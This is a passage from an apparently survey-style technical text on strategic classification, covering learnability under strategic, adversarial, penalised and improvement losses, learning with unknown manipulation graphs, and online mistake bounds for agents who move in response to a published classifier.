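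Filmus and colleagues point out that the same construction works in any language that can define the whole numbers. The sine function is enough, since x is a whole number exactly when sin(πx) = 0. They therefore exclude neighbourhoods such as the set of all y with |sin(y − x)| ≤ ε, which repeats the same interval forever. A real agent might have such a neighbourhood if it can submit an application at about the same time on any day. Over a single year, the possible times form a finite number of intervals that a formula could list, but the formula and the bound would grow with the number of days.

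Goldberg and Jerrum already observed that their conditions exclude rounding down, the sine function and what they call unnatural encodings, such as storing several real numbers in one by interleaving their decimal digits. In 1995 they thought that almost every class one might reasonably want to learn would still satisfy the conditions. That seems equally true of the classes here, but perhaps less true of the moves, because calendars and other repeating schedules are common.

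Definability is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Cut-offs, for example, keep a VC dimension of at most 1 under every neighbourhood system, including the periodic ones. A neighbourhood system that is not definable therefore needs its own analysis, and the strategic class may still be learnable under it.

### Distances that involve integrals

Using integrals can also make a neighbourhood impossible to define in the language. If the agent's input is a continuous distribution, the earth mover's distance requires a search over transport plans that each have infinitely many entries. A formula can quantify over only finitely many numbers, so the neighbourhoods need not be definable.

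Some integrals have a closed form. For example, the KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 and means μ and μ′ is (μ − μ′)²/2. If the divergence can be at most 1, an agent can shift its mean by up to √2 in either direction, so the means it can reach form the interval [μ − √2, μ + √2].

The total variation distance is half the integral of the absolute difference between two densities. For the same normal distributions, it depends on the error function erf, which no formula with exp can define. Filmus and colleagues therefore extend Main Theorem 4 to Pfaffian functions, which include erf. Roughly, these are functions built up in a finite chain, in which each function's derivative is a polynomial in the variable, the function itself and the earlier functions in the chain. For erf, the chain starts with exp(−x²), and the derivative of erf is a constant times exp(−x²).

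The example, however, doesn't require the extension. When both variances are 1, the total variation distance depends only on the gap between the means and grows with it. A fixed limit of 0.1 on this distance, for instance, lets the agent shift its mean by up to about 0.25, and a polynomial formula can express that condition. The error function matters when the limit differs between agents according to some formula, because the permitted shift then varies in a way that exp alone may not describe.

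## Do the results survive when the loss or the agents' aims change?

Definability guarantees learnability under the strategic loss. Researchers have also studied three losses that keep the neighbourhoods but count errors differently. Under two of them, every class of finite VC dimension is learnable, including the coded classes that are unlearnable under the strategic loss.

### Four losses and three agents

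Suppose the learner publishes h, and an agent starts at x with true label y.

- Strategic loss: an error occurs if the agent seeks acceptance and the resulting decision differs from y.
- Adversarial loss: an error occurs if h gives any point of N_x a label other than y.
- Penalised loss: an error occurs if h(x) differs from y, or if h rejects x but accepts another point of N_x, so that the agent has a reason to move.
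- Improvement loss: the agent seeks acceptance, and its true label becomes that of the point where it ends up. An error occurs if the decision there is wrong. If the agent can reach several accepted points, this loss assumes the worst choice.

Three agents start at points 1, 2 and 3, and each can move to an adjacent point. The agent at 1 should be rejected and the other two accepted. For the improvement loss, an agent is qualified exactly when it ends up at 2 or 3. The table lists the agents for whom each published rule makes an error.

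| Published rule | Strategic | Adversarial | Penalised | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only 3 | none | 2, 3 | 2 | none |
| Accept 2 and 3 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | none |
| Accept all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept only 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

The best rule depends on the loss. Accepting only 3 makes no strategic errors, but under the adversarial loss, accepting everybody is the best of the eight possible rules. Every rule makes some penalised errors under that loss, because a rule that made none would have to accept exactly 2 and 3, which gives the agent at 1 a reason to move.

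In the last row, the agent at 2 gains acceptance by moving to 1, but the move makes it unqualified. Attias and colleagues give the example of an athlete whose strength training reduces their endurance.

### Agents who want the wrong decision

The strategic and adversarial losses agree on agents who should be rejected, because both count an error exactly when the agent can reach an accepted point. For agents who should be accepted, the strategic loss counts an error when every point within reach is rejected, whereas the adversarial loss counts an error when any point within reach is rejected.

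Cullina and colleagues model an adversary by giving each classifier a third output, "always wrong", for inputs whose neighbourhood contains both accepted and rejected points. Their adversarial VC dimension is the largest n such that, for some n inputs with fixed labels, the class can produce all 2ⁿ patterns of right and wrong decisions. If this dimension is finite, ERM with the adversarial loss learns the class. For linear classifiers and uniform moves, they showed that the dimension is d + 1 − dim(V), a formula that Sundaram and colleagues later extended to agents with arbitrary preferences.

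The adversarial VC dimension can also be much higher than the ordinary one. In an example by Cullina and colleagues, each classifier accepts a single point with whole-number coordinates, so the class has VC dimension 1. The adversary can change each coordinate by up to 1. Suppose two agents in the plane start at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and both should be rejected. Accepting (0, 0) causes errors for both agents, accepting (0, 1) only for the first, accepting (1, 0) only for the second, and accepting (1, 1) for neither. With d coordinates, the same pattern gives an adversarial VC dimension of at least d. Since both agents should be rejected, the example raises the strategic VC dimension in the same way.

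Sundaram and colleagues proved that the adversarial VC dimension always equals the strategic VC dimension of a population in which agents may have preference +r or −r. Agents with +r want to be accepted and agents with −r want to be rejected, and each succeeds if h makes the decision it wants at some point within reach. Suppose that those with +r should be rejected and those with −r should be accepted. Each agent then succeeds exactly when the adversarial loss counts an error, so the patterns of decisions and errors match one to one.

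This equality doesn't make the two learning problems equally hard, because in the adversarial one each agent's aim depends on its true label.

### How a majority vote defeats the adversary

A proper learner has to publish a classifier from H, and Montasser and colleagues proved that such learners can fail under the adversarial loss even if H has VC dimension 1. The proof uses their coded class, in which no two classifiers reject the same point. For a sample of m examples, the class is built on 3m inputs placed far apart and has one classifier for each subset of m inputs. The adversary can make that classifier err at exactly the m inputs in its subset.

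Let the true classifier be one of these, and let the population be uniform over the 2m inputs where the adversary can't make it err, all of which should be accepted. A sample of m examples leaves at least m of them unseen, and the learner can't tell these from the m inputs outside the population. Every classifier in H is vulnerable at m inputs. Even if the learner picks one that isn't vulnerable at any input it has seen, on average at least m/2 of its vulnerable inputs lie in the population. The expected adversarial loss is therefore at least 1/4.

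An improper learner can take a majority vote of any three classifiers in H. No two of them reject the same point, so the vote accepts every point, and the adversary can't cause any errors.

Montasser and colleagues extended this idea to every class of finite VC dimension. In the realizable case, where some classifier in H has zero adversarial loss, the method works as follows.

1. For each small group of sampled examples, find a classifier in H that is correct on every permitted version of each example in the group.
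2. List every permitted version of every sampled input, and give it the label of the original.
3. Combine the classifiers from step 1 by boosting, a method that repeatedly adds a classifier to correct the errors of the earlier ones, until a majority is correct on every version in the list.
4. Shorten the vote to a few classifiers. The result then depends on only a few examples, and rules of this kind perform about as well on new data as on the sample.

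There may be infinitely many permitted versions, but the method can treat two of them as one if each classifier from step 1 gives both the same label.

The sample size is of order d·d*/ε, apart from logarithmic factors and a term for δ. The dual VC dimension, d*, is the size of the largest set of classifiers in H for which every pattern of acceptance and rejection occurs at some input. It is always below 2^(d+1), so for d = 10 the product d·d* could reach about 20,000. For linear classifiers, d* is of order d. A similar result holds in the agnostic case, with a sample size that grows roughly as 1/ε².

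Under the strategic loss, this method fails at step 2, because the learner can't infer from a positive example how to label the other points in the neighbourhood. No other improper method avoids this problem, since strategic learning of H is equivalent to ordinary learning of H^N.

Montasser and colleagues point out that adversarial learning, by contrast, cannot in general be treated as ordinary learning of a modified class. In their example, the classifiers can produce every pattern of errors on inputs that should all be accepted. But the coin-flip argument needs a correct classifier for each possible labelling of the inputs.

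### Counting manipulation as an error

The strategic loss ignores the burden on creditworthy applicants who have to inflate their scores to reach the bank's cut-off of 640. In *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, Tosca Lechner and Ruth Urner propose the penalised loss to account for this burden. They call it "strategic loss", but it differs from the strategic loss used here.

With any cut-off from 620 to 640, every applicant in the 20 points below the cut-off counts as a penalised error, because those below 620 get in wrongly and those at 620 or above have to move to get in. The bank therefore does best by putting the cut-off where the fewest applicants lie in that 20-point range. The strategic loss, by contrast, is always lowest at 640, even if there are very few undeserving applicants between 600 and 619 and very many creditworthy ones between 620 and 639.

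Lechner and Urner analyse learnability through the loss class, which contains, for each classifier, the set of labelled inputs on which it errs. An agent with a reason to move counts as an error whatever its label. The loss class can have infinite VC dimension even if H has VC dimension 1. An agent who should be rejected counts as an error exactly when it can reach an accepted point, so the coded points again produce every pattern.

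For every VC dimension, even infinite, Lechner and Urner give a class whose loss class has that dimension but which still needs only about log(1/δ)/ε examples in the realizable case. They also prove that every class of finite VC dimension is learnable under the penalised loss, though sometimes only by an improper learner.

The proof treats the penalised loss as a one-sided adversarial loss. Only the decision at x counts if the agent should be accepted, but an adversary may move the agent anywhere in N_x if it should be rejected. The learner can therefore complete step 2 of Montasser and colleagues' method, because a positive example labels x and a negative example labels all of N_x.

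The theorem is compatible with the negative result for the strategic loss because the learner is now compared with a different best classifier. The coded class on the line gives an example, with a population of anchors, half of which should be accepted. As long as no accepted point coincides with an anchor, every classifier in the class rejects every anchor at its original position. Each anchor that should be accepted is therefore a penalised error, so no classifier in the class has a loss below 1/2. Rejecting everyone has a loss of exactly 1/2, so the learner can match the best classifier without any data. Under the strategic loss, one classifier in the class makes no errors on this population, but the learner can't find it.

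Proper learning also succeeds, using ERM with the penalised loss, if both H and the family of sets of agents who have a reason to move have finite VC dimension. Lechner and Urner believe that many natural situations satisfy this condition.

### Moves that make the agent better

The improvement loss suits candidates who study for an exam and learn the subject. In the basic model of Attias and colleagues, a classifier f* in H gives the true label of every point.

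If agents really improve when they move, a learner can reach zero error after finitely many examples. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, everyone who scores at least some unknown θ is qualified, and agents can raise their score by 0.05. The learner publishes the lowest score of any qualified person in the sample. With 59 examples, there is at least a 95% chance that this cut-off is no more than 0.05 above θ. Every qualified person can then reach it, and anyone else who reaches it becomes qualified by doing so. Under the strategic loss, only a cut-off of exactly θ + 0.05 would avoid all errors.

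This method accepts nobody who might be unqualified. Attias and colleagues generalise it to intersection-closed classes, in which the overlap of any two classifiers' accepted regions is also the accepted region of a classifier in the class. Single intervals and axis-parallel boxes are examples, provided the class includes the rule that rejects everybody. The learner publishes the smallest classifier that accepts all positive examples. Its accepted region lies inside that of f*, so everyone who moves into it becomes qualified. The classifier errs only on qualified agents who are rejected and can't reach the accepted region, and it would also misclassify them if nobody could move. These classes are therefore learnable if their VC dimension is finite, whatever moves are available.

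Attias and colleagues also tested cautious classifiers, trained with a heavier penalty for false positives, on three real data sets and one synthetic one. These classifiers often started with a higher error rate, but the rate fell quickly as agents could improve more, in some cases to zero.

### Neither gaming nor improvement is always easier

The coded class on the line is unlearnable under the strategic loss but easy to learn with improvements. The learner can use the same method as for fixed inputs, publishing f* if a positive example identifies it and rejecting everybody otherwise. This works because everyone who moves under f* lands on a truly positive point.

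Conversely, unions of two intervals show that a finite strategic VC dimension doesn't guarantee learning with improvements. In an example from Attias and colleagues, only agents in the outer quarters of the line can move, and the class can't be learned with improvements because the learner can't locate the one unqualified point in the middle half. If the same moves don't change the true label, any rule that accepts at least one point accepts all the outer agents. The class can then shatter only sets in the middle half or a single outer agent, so its strategic VC dimension is 4 and it is learnable.

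Attias and colleagues state this as a theorem, but their proof uses different moves and has a gap. The proof overlooks that agents stay put if the classifier already accepts them. With the moves in the proof, a learner that accepts everything from 1/2 upwards almost surely makes no errors. The theorem still holds because the example with the outer quarters proves it.

That example relies on the worst-case choice of destination, where all the outer agents move to the one unqualified point out of infinitely many accepted ones. If each agent instead picked an accepted point at random, almost none would land there, and accepting the whole middle half would cause no errors.

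### When cautious learning works

*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) shows that a proper learner can learn a class H with improvements, for all possible moves and populations, exactly when H has finite VC dimension and is "nearly minimally consistent". H is nearly minimally consistent if, for every sample that contains at least one negative example and fits some classifier in H, one of the classifiers that fit accepts only points that all the others also accept.

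Unions of two closed intervals fail this test. Suppose 1, 2 and 3 are positive examples and 10 is a negative one. A learner could accept either the point 1 and the interval from 2 to 3, or the interval from 1 to 2 and the point 3. No union of two closed intervals that fits the sample lies inside both of these regions.

This becomes an impossibility result if the population consists of these four agents in equal shares and only the agent at 10 can move. If the learner accepts 1 and everything from 2 to 3, the points that are actually qualified may be 3 and everything from 1 to 2. The agent at 10 can then move to 2.5, where it is accepted but unqualified, so a quarter of the population is misclassified. More examples don't help, since the learner already knows all four labels. An improper learner could accept only 1, 2 and 3, so the agent at 10 would have to move to a point known to be qualified.

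Sharma and Sun show that accepting only the positive examples in the sample can work even for classes of infinite VC dimension. This rule requires that agents can move some fixed distance in every direction and that the population is not too spread out. Suppose all inputs lie between 0 and 1 and agents can move by 0.05. We can divide this interval into 20 segments of length 0.05. Once the sample contains a positive example from a segment, everyone in that segment can reach it. The rule can therefore err only on qualified agents in segments where the sample has no positive example. About 2,400 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05, even if H contains every possible classifier. Under the strategic loss, the same rule would also accept every unqualified agent near a positive example.

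*Online Learning with Improving Agents* (2026) extends the model to more than two labels and to agents who have to pay for improvements.

### Moves that improve an agent's chances

Attias and colleagues assume that a point's position determines whether the agent there is qualified. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) instead assume that each point x has a probability η(x) of a positive outcome. An agent that moves gets a new label, drawn with the probability at its new position. A borrower who raises a score from 630 to 640 therefore becomes as likely to repay as borrowers who started at 640.

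For a single feature and an η that rises steadily with it, they compare three cut-offs: the best one if nobody moves, the best one under the strategic loss, and the best one if moves change the outcome. The third always lies between the other two. For example, suppose scores are evenly spread, agents can raise their scores by up to 1, and η follows the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(5−x)), which reaches 50% at a score of 5. The best cut-off is then 5 if nobody moves, 6 under the strategic loss, and about 5.94 if moves change the outcome. In this example, a learner who can't tell how much agents will improve loses little by treating them all as gaming.

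For linear classifiers with d features, Shrivastava and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed grows about in proportion to d. They assume that η depends on a weighted sum of the features and never falls as this sum rises, and that the cost of a move is a weighted sum of the increases in the features. They also assume that the learner knows η. If the learner estimates it instead, the guarantee includes an additional error from the estimate.

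The assumption about η is probably the weakest part of the model. It fails for parents who buy books and leave them unread, since this doesn't improve their child's chances at school. In practice, many agents can both improve and game the classifier. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) studies classifiers for such agents, with the aim of rewarding only improvement.

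### Two benchmarks

Claims that learning is impossible depend on the benchmark the learner has to match. In PAC learning, the benchmark is the lowest loss that any classifier in H achieves once agents respond. A stricter benchmark is agreement with the true labelling f*, which requires near-zero error even if the agents' movement makes that unattainable.

One of Attias and colleagues' examples uses the stricter benchmark. Everybody can move anywhere, half the population is qualified, and H contains the rules that accept everybody, nobody or a single point. If moves are real improvements, the learner can publish the rule that accepts only one positive example from its sample, and everyone moves there and becomes qualified. A sample of five contains a positive example with probability about 97%. Attias and colleagues note that under the strategic loss, every learner has an error of at least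 1/2.

The class is still strategically learnable. Its strategic class contains only two classifiers, one that accepts everybody and one that rejects everybody. Each misclassifies half the population, so the learner can match the better one without seeing any data. The example shows only that gaming lowers the achievable accuracy, as it did in the exam with extra work.

When agents can improve, the two benchmarks coincide whenever f* belongs to H. If the learner publishes f*, everyone who moves becomes qualified, and anyone who stays rejected is unqualified, so f* makes no errors. The impossibility result for two intervals therefore holds against both benchmarks.

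The negative result for the coded class under the strategic loss also holds against the PAC benchmark, since one of the class's classifiers makes no errors after agents move. But this result and the positive result for improvements concern different populations. With improvements, a classifier in H determines the true labels, so only isolated points are positive. In the strategic impossibility proof, a classifier in H^N determines the labels, and agents deserve acceptance if they can reach one of those points.

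## What if the learner does not know the moves, or meets agents one at a time?

Strategic ERM needs the neighbourhood of every agent in the sample, but a bank may know an applicant's credit score without knowing whether they could open another credit card or move to a better-paid job. Cohen and colleagues therefore give the learner a finite family G of candidate manipulation graphs that includes the true one. In each graph, at most k arrows leave any input. The learner sees each training agent before and after it moves, but does not see the other moves the agent could have made.

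### Why a graph can fit every observed move and still be wrong

For each training agent, at some input x, the learner publishes a rule that accepts everything except x. The agent then moves to a point within its reach, which Cohen and colleagues assume it picks at random. The learner can't rely on just any candidate graph that contains all the observed moves, because they show only which moves are possible, and a graph with extra arrows always fits them.

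Suppose all applicants at x deserve a loan and can only move by opening another credit card. Graph A contains just this move, while graph B also includes changing jobs. Every observed move is a new card, which fits both graphs. If the learner adopts B, it may publish a rule that accepts only people who have changed jobs. This rule would make no errors if B were correct, but it actually rejects all of these applicants.

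Cohen and colleagues solve this by preferring graphs with few arrows. The learner considers every pair of a graph and a classifier that fits the observed moves and the true labels, picks the pair whose graph has the fewest arrows leaving the sampled inputs, and publishes that pair's classifier. In the example, it chooses A. If B were the true graph, about half of the observed moves would be job changes, and the chance that A would still fit after ten observations would be only 1 in 1,024.

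In the general argument, the true graph also fits the data, so the chosen graph has no more arrows on the sample than the true one, and therefore no more superfluous arrows than missing ones. Missing arrows show up in the data because an agent with at most k moves uses each one with probability at least 1/k. The share of agents whose neighbourhood the chosen graph gets wrong is therefore at most 2k times the probability that a move contradicts the graph. If k = 10 and one move in a thousand contradicts the graph, at least 98% of the neighbourhoods are right.

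In the realizable case, the learner needs a number of examples of order

(d log(kd) log(1/ε) + (k + log(1/ε)) log|G| + k log(1/δ))/ε.

For d = k = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, with constant factors set to 1, this gives about 5,200 examples for a thousand candidate graphs and 6,900 for a million. The corresponding figure for a known graph is 2,800. Cohen and colleagues also show that some dependence on log|G| is unavoidable, although in their proof they choose the true graph after drawing the sample.

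If no candidate graph is exactly right, the learner can't insist on a perfect fit. It instead looks for a graph that minimises

2 × (share of observed moves missing from the graph) + (average number of arrows)/k.

This score is only a rough guide to how many neighbourhoods are wrong. If an agent has k moves and the graph omits one, the whole neighbourhood counts as wrong, but only one of the k moves reveals the error. The guarantee is therefore weaker by a factor of k. If a share Δ of the neighbourhoods is wrong in the best candidate graph, the learner's strategic loss is at most 6kΔ + ε above the lowest in H. With Δ = 1%, this bound already allows 30 percentage points of extra error at k = 5, and at k = 17 it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a better method can avoid this factor of k.

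The training procedure would also require a bank to see each applicant's original data, publish a different rule for each applicant, and lend to everyone who can change any of their data.

### Learning from the shift that each classifier causes

Lechner, Urner and Ben-David (2023), in *Strategic Classification with Unknown User Manipulations*, require less information. They consider a university that has records of former students, including who graduated. Each year it publishes admission criteria, and applicants may change their applications in response. The university has to set the next criteria before it knows how the new students will do, and it never learns what an application would have looked like under other criteria. So the learner has one labelled sample of unmoved inputs, followed by unlabelled samples that have moved in response to the latest classifier.

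This information is enough because the candidate graphs must be nested, meaning that of any two graphs, one contains all the moves of the other. The graphs are nested if everyone can raise a score by up to r points and only r is unknown, or if the learner knows what each move costs but not how much agents value acceptance.

If the university publishes a pass mark of 640 and somebody applies with 625, then r must be below 15, since that person would otherwise have reached the pass mark. If 12% of the original sample scored between 620 and 639 but almost nobody in the new sample does, then most of these people must have moved up, and r is probably close to 20 or higher. The learner can draw both conclusions without labels and without matching applications to the same people's earlier scores.

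Lechner and colleagues turn this into a binary search. They use the penalised loss, which also counts an error when an agent has a reason to move. The learner uses the labelled sample to list about 1/ε candidate graphs in order of size, then publishes the best classifier for the middle one. If more agents move than would under the middle graph, the true graph is larger, and the learner discards the middle graph and all smaller ones. Otherwise it discards the larger ones. If the true graph is among those, the published classifier is already close to the best, so discarding them does no harm. The search takes on the order of log(1/ε) rounds, or about five for ε = 0.05.

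In the realizable case, the learner needs only one round and no moved data. It chooses the largest graph under which some classifier makes no errors on the labelled sample. Cohen and colleagues use the opposite rule because the losses differ. Under the penalised loss, extra moves can only add errors, so a classifier that makes no errors under a large graph also makes none under any smaller one. Under the strategic loss, deserving agents may need to move to be accepted, so a learner that overestimates their moves may reject them.

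Each pair of a classifier and a candidate graph determines a set of agents who have a reason to move. These guarantees for proper learners require the collection of all such sets to have finite VC dimension. Without this condition, a proper learner can fail even on nested graphs. Lechner and colleagues show that an improper learner, which uses a version of the majority vote from adversarial learning, still succeeds in the realizable case whenever H has finite VC dimension.

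### Agents who arrive one at a time

So far, the learner could train on a random sample before its errors counted. In online learning, errors count from the first round, and an adversary may choose the agents. In each round the learner publishes a classifier, one agent responds, and the learner finds out whether its decision was correct. In the realizable case, some classifier in H would make no mistakes on the whole sequence. A learner's mistake bound is the largest number of mistakes it can make on any realizable sequence, however long.

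Without movement, the best possible mistake bound is the Littlestone dimension of H. An adversary's plan can be drawn as a tree in which each node holds an input and has two branches, one for each label. H shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some classifier in H assigns all the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension L is the depth of the deepest complete tree that H shatters. An adversary who uses such a tree can always declare the learner's prediction wrong and follow the branch for the other label, which forces L mistakes.

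Nick Littlestone matched this number in 1988 with an algorithm described in *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024). The algorithm keeps all classifiers that fit the data so far. For each new input, it groups them by the label they predict and chooses the label whose group has the higher Littlestone dimension. Every mistake then lowers the dimension of the remaining class by at least one.

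The Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension and can be much larger. Cut-offs on the real line have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can keep presenting the midpoint of the interval where the cut-off might still lie. If credit scores are whole numbers from 300 to 850, there are only 552 different cut-offs, and the Littlestone dimension is 9.

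### The price of not seeing the original input

Now let agents move on a known graph with at most k moves per input. If the learner sees the agent's original input x before it publishes a rule, it can accept the agent by publishing a rule that accepts only x, or reject the agent by publishing a rule that rejects everything. The problem is then ordinary online learning of H^N, and the best mistake bound is the Littlestone dimension of H^N. Cohen and colleagues show that this dimension is at most of order L log k. The factor log k is necessary on the graph with hubs from their VC lower bound.

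A deterministic learner (one that makes no random choices) may make about Lk mistakes if it has to publish its rule before it knows anything about the agent. An example is a star with a centre and k leaves, where an agent at the centre can move to any leaf and an agent at a leaf can move to the centre. Each classifier in H accepts exactly one leaf, so L = 1. Agents who start at the centre or at the leaf the true classifier accepts should be accepted, and agents who start at any other leaf should be rejected. The adversary can respond to the learner's rules as follows.

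| Published rule | Agent | Where the learner sees it | Leaves ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | At the centre, deserving | Centre | None |
| Accept only the centre | At some leaf, undeserving | Centre | None |
| Accept one leaf | At that leaf, undeserving | That leaf | One |

The learner makes a mistake in each of these rounds. Rules that accept several points do no better, so the adversary can force k − 1 mistakes on one star and L(k − 1) on L separate stars. A learner that saw each original input first would make only one mistake on a star. It would accept every agent at the centre and reject every agent at a leaf until a mistake revealed the right leaf.

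This gap doesn't exist for random samples, because accepting everybody during training doesn't count against the learner. Online, each undeserving agent it accepts this way is a mistake.

### How the learner copes with hidden inputs

Cohen and colleagues nearly match this lower bound with an algorithm that makes at most on the order of Lk log k mistakes. It runs many copies of an ordinary online learner, such as Littlestone's algorithm, and gives each copy, called an expert, a weight. The published rule accepts a point if the experts that accept it hold at least 1/(2(k + 1)) of the total weight, which is one sixth for k = 2.

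Suppose each classifier in H accepts a single point, and there is one expert, with weight 1, that rejects everything. A deserving agent starts at x and can move to a or b.

1. The published rule rejects everything, so the agent stays at x and the learner makes a false negative mistake. The true classifier must accept x, a or b, but the learner can't tell which.
2. The learner replaces the expert with three copies. It tells one copy that x is positive, one that a is positive and one that b is positive. The three share half of the old weight, so each has weight 1/6. One of them now has correct information.
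3. Each copy holds a third of the total weight, so the next rule accepts x, a and b. An undeserving agent from elsewhere moves to a and gets in, which is a false positive mistake.
4. The learner sees the agent at a and doesn't know where it started. But since the agent should have been rejected, the true classifier must reject every point within its reach, including a. The learner tells the expert that accepted a that this was wrong, and halves its weight to 1/12.

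The low threshold for acceptance ensures that the learner removes a large share of the weight after a false negative. If the rule rejects all k + 1 points in an agent's neighbourhood, then for each point, the experts that accept it hold less than 1/(2(k + 1)) of the weight. Experts that reject the entire neighbourhood therefore hold more than half of the weight, and splitting them removes at least a quarter of the total. After a false positive, the learner can be sure of removing only 1/(4(k + 1)) of the weight, which is why the number of mistakes grows with k.

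One line of experts always receives correct information. It makes at most L mistakes, and each mistake divides its weight by at most 2(k + 1). The total weight can't fall below the weight of this line, so the learner makes at most 4(k + 1)L ln(2(k + 1)) mistakes. For k = 10 and L = 1, that is 136. If the learner sees the original input first, it can use an ordinary weighted majority. Each of the learner's mistakes then removes a quarter of the total weight, and the limit drops to 12.

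### The strategic Littlestone dimension

Bounds in terms of L and k can be far too high. Suppose everyone can move anywhere among N points, and H contains all possible classifiers. Then L is N and k is N − 1, so the bound grows faster than N². But every published rule accepts either everybody or nobody, so a learner that starts with one of these outcomes and switches after a mistake makes at most one mistake.

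Ahmadi and colleagues therefore define a dimension that depends on both H and the graph. It again uses a tree, but the branches now correspond to what the learner could observe after a mistake. A node with input x has one branch for a deserving agent who is rejected at x, and one for each point v that an undeserving agent at x could present and be accepted. An agent with k moves can present k + 1 points, counting x itself, so the node has k + 2 branches.

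A path is consistent if some h in H agrees with every observation on it. A rejected agent hasn't moved, so after a false negative at x, h^N must accept x. A false positive at v is less informative, because the agent could have come from any input that can reach v, so h^N only has to reject at least one of these inputs. The strategic Littlestone dimension is the maximum depth of a tree whose paths are all consistent.

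Ahmadi and colleagues prove that this dimension equals the best mistake bound a deterministic learner can achieve, for every class and every graph. Their algorithm keeps all classifiers that fit the observations so far. It accepts a point v exactly when seeing an undeserving agent there would lower the dimension of the remaining class. The dimension is 1 in the example where everyone can move anywhere, and k − 1 for the star. In the star, H^N has an ordinary Littlestone dimension of 1, so the remaining k − 2 mistakes arise because the learner does not see where agents start.

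The characterisation applies to the realizable case. If even the best classifier in H makes m mistakes, Ahmadi and colleagues bound the learner's mistakes by a quantity of order k(m + S log T), where S is the strategic Littlestone dimension and T is the number of agents, plus a term for the number of inputs from which agents can reach the same point. The factor k in front of m is a serious weakness, since with k = 10 the learner could make about 1,000 mistakes when the best classifier makes 100. Earlier work shows that deterministic learners can't avoid this factor.

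### When the graph is unknown as well

Cohen and colleagues combine the two difficulties. Their learner knows only the family G, but sees the original input x first and the moved input afterwards. It accepts every point that at most half of the remaining graphs connect to x. If an undeserving agent moves from x to such a point, the true graph must connect the two, so the learner can discard the graphs that don't, which are at least half of those remaining. With 1,000 candidates, this can happen at most nine times. For all other points, the learner follows the expert algorithm. In total, it makes at most on the order of Lk log k + log|G| mistakes.

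The number of mistakes can depend on when the learner sees an agent's original input. Suppose agents can move between A and B, and between B and one of n possible points C_i, but the learner doesn't know which one. The true classifier accepts only that point. A learner that sees the original input before publishing its rule knows that agents at B should be accepted, because they can move to the accepted point, and that agents at A should not. If it sees both the original and the moved input only after publishing its rule, any deterministic learner can be forced into n − 1 mistakes. Rejecting everything is wrong for an agent at B, accepting B wrongly accepts an agent from A, and accepting a wrong C_i rules out only that point.

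Ahmadi and colleagues gave the first bounds for learners that see only the moved input. In the realizable case, their bound is, up to logarithmic factors, the largest strategic Littlestone dimension of any candidate graph times the largest number of moves any input has when all the candidate graphs are combined. In the chain example, B has about n moves in the combined graph, so the bound is of order n, which is nearly the best possible.

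### What random choices can gain

An adversary can predict a deterministic learner's next rule and choose the agent accordingly. A randomised learner can avoid most of the mistakes on the star by accepting one of the remaining leaves at random. An undeserving agent at a leaf is accepted with probability one over the number of leaves remaining. If it is rejected, it stays put, so the learner sees it there and can rule out that leaf without having made a mistake. Ahmadi and colleagues show that the expected number of mistakes on a star with k leaves is at most log k. For 1,000 leaves, their calculation gives about 6.5 expected mistakes instead of 999.

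*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* shows that randomisation doesn't always help this much. For T agents, it gives a learner whose expected number of mistakes is at most on the order of √(TL log k) or Lk log k, whichever is smaller. It also constructs classes for which every learner makes at least on the order of √(TL) or Lk mistakes, whichever is smaller. Once T exceeds Lk², Lk is the smaller of these, so randomisation can't improve on the deterministic lower bound in the worst case. With L = 1 and k = 100, that takes about 10,000 agents.

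The learner achieves the upper bound by mixing two kinds of rule. It usually applies a classifier drawn at random from those that still fit, but occasionally it accepts everybody, which reveals the agent's original input. If 30% of the remaining classifiers would misjudge the next agent, a randomly drawn one makes a mistake with probability 30%, while accepting everybody lets the learner eliminate that 30%. The more likely a mistake is, the more classifiers the learner can eliminate by accepting everybody.

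Undeserving agents reveal themselves on the star, so the lower bound needs a graph on which they don't. This graph has inputs u₁, …, uₙ and points p₁, …, pₙ, and an agent at u_i can move to every p except p_i. Each classifier accepts a single p. If the true classifier accepts p_i, the adversary repeatedly sends an undeserving agent from u_i. Whenever the learner accepts a different point, the agent moves there and is accepted, and the learner finds out only that this one guess was wrong. Accepting everybody would reveal u_i, but three additional inputs allow the adversary to punish a learner that often accepts everybody.

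In the agnostic case, randomisation achieves more. The usual measure is regret, the number of mistakes beyond those the best classifier in H would have made if agents had responded to it. The paper's learner has an expected regret of order √(T log|H|), the same as without movement. It has to be improper, because it sometimes accepts everybody even if no classifier in H does. With T = 10,000, |H| = 1,000 and constants set to 1, the formula gives about 260, and the paper's lower bound for proper learners gives about 1,260.

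These results assume that the learner shows each agent the drawn classifier before the agent moves. If agents know only the probabilities, regret can grow in proportion to T. Keeping the draw secret helped in the earlier coin-toss example only because agents lost something by moving, whereas on a manipulation graph they lose nothing by moving to a neighbour.

### Does it help to hide the classifier?

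A bank might keep its current rule secret to prevent gaming. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies what happens if agents still know the earlier rules, as applicants do when universities publish past cut-off scores. In its model, agents respond to a weighted average of all previous classifiers. The most recent of these has weight 1, the one before it γ, then γ² and so on, for some γ between 0 and 1. If γ is close to 0, agents respond almost entirely to the most recent past rule, and if it is close to 1, they give all past rules nearly equal weight.

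Hiding the classifier makes the worst case worse. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best bound for a deterministic learner that reveals its rule is of order Lk. For hidden rules, Shao and colleagues give an upper bound of order Lk·k_in/(1 − γ), again ignoring logarithmic factors, or |H| if that is smaller. Here k_in is the largest number of inputs from which agents can reach the same point.

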